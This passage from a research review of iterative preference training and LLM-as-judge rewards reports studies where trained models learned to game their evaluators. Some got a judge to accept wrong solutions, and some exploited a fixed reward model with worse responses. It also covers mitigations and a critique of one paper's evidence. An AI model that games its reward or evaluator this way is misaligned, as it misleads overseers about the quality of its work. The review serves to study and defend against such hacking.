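Changing the judging procedure worked much better than changing the judge. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the candidate's reduced this to 1 per cent, because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Using these verdicts as the training reward also prevented the drift. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and answers it can compare, so it does not extend easily to essays or advice.

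*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure in longer training. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

### Traits that grow from round to round

Repeated training can amplify a trait even without a judge. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism. They then ran several rounds of DPO, always marking the latest model's response as preferred over the initial model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly stayed the same or faded.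 It grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped growing after the second round.

The earlier formula for labelling by source suggests why restarting from the initial model helps. Let r be the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the latest model to its probability under the initial one. Labelling by source makes r the reward, and at β = 1 DPO's exact solution adds r to the log-probabilities of whichever model the round starts from. Continuing from the latest model therefore doubles r every round, while restarting leaves it unchanged. At a smaller β, the exact solution would amplify the trait in both cases, but real training usually stops well short of that solution.

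Fresh labels from an outside judge can eventually stop an irrelevant feature from spreading. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026) studied a model whose better responses tended to share such a feature. They trained it for five rounds with fresh GPT-4.1 labels. The feature kept spreading in rounds 2 and 3 and was largely suppressed only in round 5, when response quality also improved more slowly. By then, most new pairs had the feature in both responses, so it predicted the label less well.

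### More prompts with the same reward model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses at every step. Adding prompts gives it more text to score but no new information about quality. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and declined afterward.

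Their main reward model compared each response with a reference, which was a correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled responses for other tasks. On about 90 per cent of the new prompts, it scored the response above the reference. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and exploited the reward model. This exploitation became more frequent and severe as scores rose.

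Keeping only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest scores raised the average of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1 on a difficult test set. Training on coding and mathematics first brought it to 35.4. In tests with a smaller model, keeping 20 or 50 per cent gave worse results. Adding more prompts therefore hurt results when it gave the model more opportunities to exploit the same errors.

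Scores rose for longer when rewards were tied to checkable answers. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running code, scores rose throughout training. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model was given a correct answer for comparison, and until about step 2,100 on tasks where it was not. The kinds of task also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

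### Whether a cautious start helps

Developers often run DPO on a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a high β in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, although one might expect it to help by keeping the model close to familiar text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with β at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then optimized each version against three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of hacking, which adds up the periods in which the rescaled proxy reward exceeds the rescaled accuracy, came to 31, 43 and 146 respectively.

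This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the measure doesn't account for the gap between proxy and accuracy being negative for most of training. All three models had nearly the same entropy (a measure of variety) after DPO, although Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes responses less varied. Their proof shows that entropy should rise with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

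The result is a reason not to assume that cautious DPO protects later training, but it does not justify lowering β. The reward models stayed fixed during the second stage, so the experiment does not show whether fresh labels would have prevented the hacking.

### When fresh labels correct the proxy

Fresh labels can correct an error only if the new pairs compare responses that have the fault with otherwise similar responses that don't, and the judge prefers the ones without it. An over-optimized model may produce the fault every time, leaving no responses without it to compare. Keeping old pairs, restarting from the original model, and searching for pairs that the reward model gets wrong all help preserve the contrast.

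If the judge favors flawed answers, fresh labels in each round only repeat its mistake on new text. In Zhou's experiment, the fresh labels were worse than the old ones because training had filled the new data with wrong answers that the judge accepted.

A developer can test for this with a small number of human labels in each round. Suppose people and the judge both compare 1,000 responses from the latest model with responses from the previous one. At Banerjee and colleagues' price, the human labels would cost about $1,300, and the latest model's win rate among people would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the judge still favours the latest model in 60 per cent of comparisons but people favour it in only 50 per cent, another round of labels from the same judge is unlikely to help.
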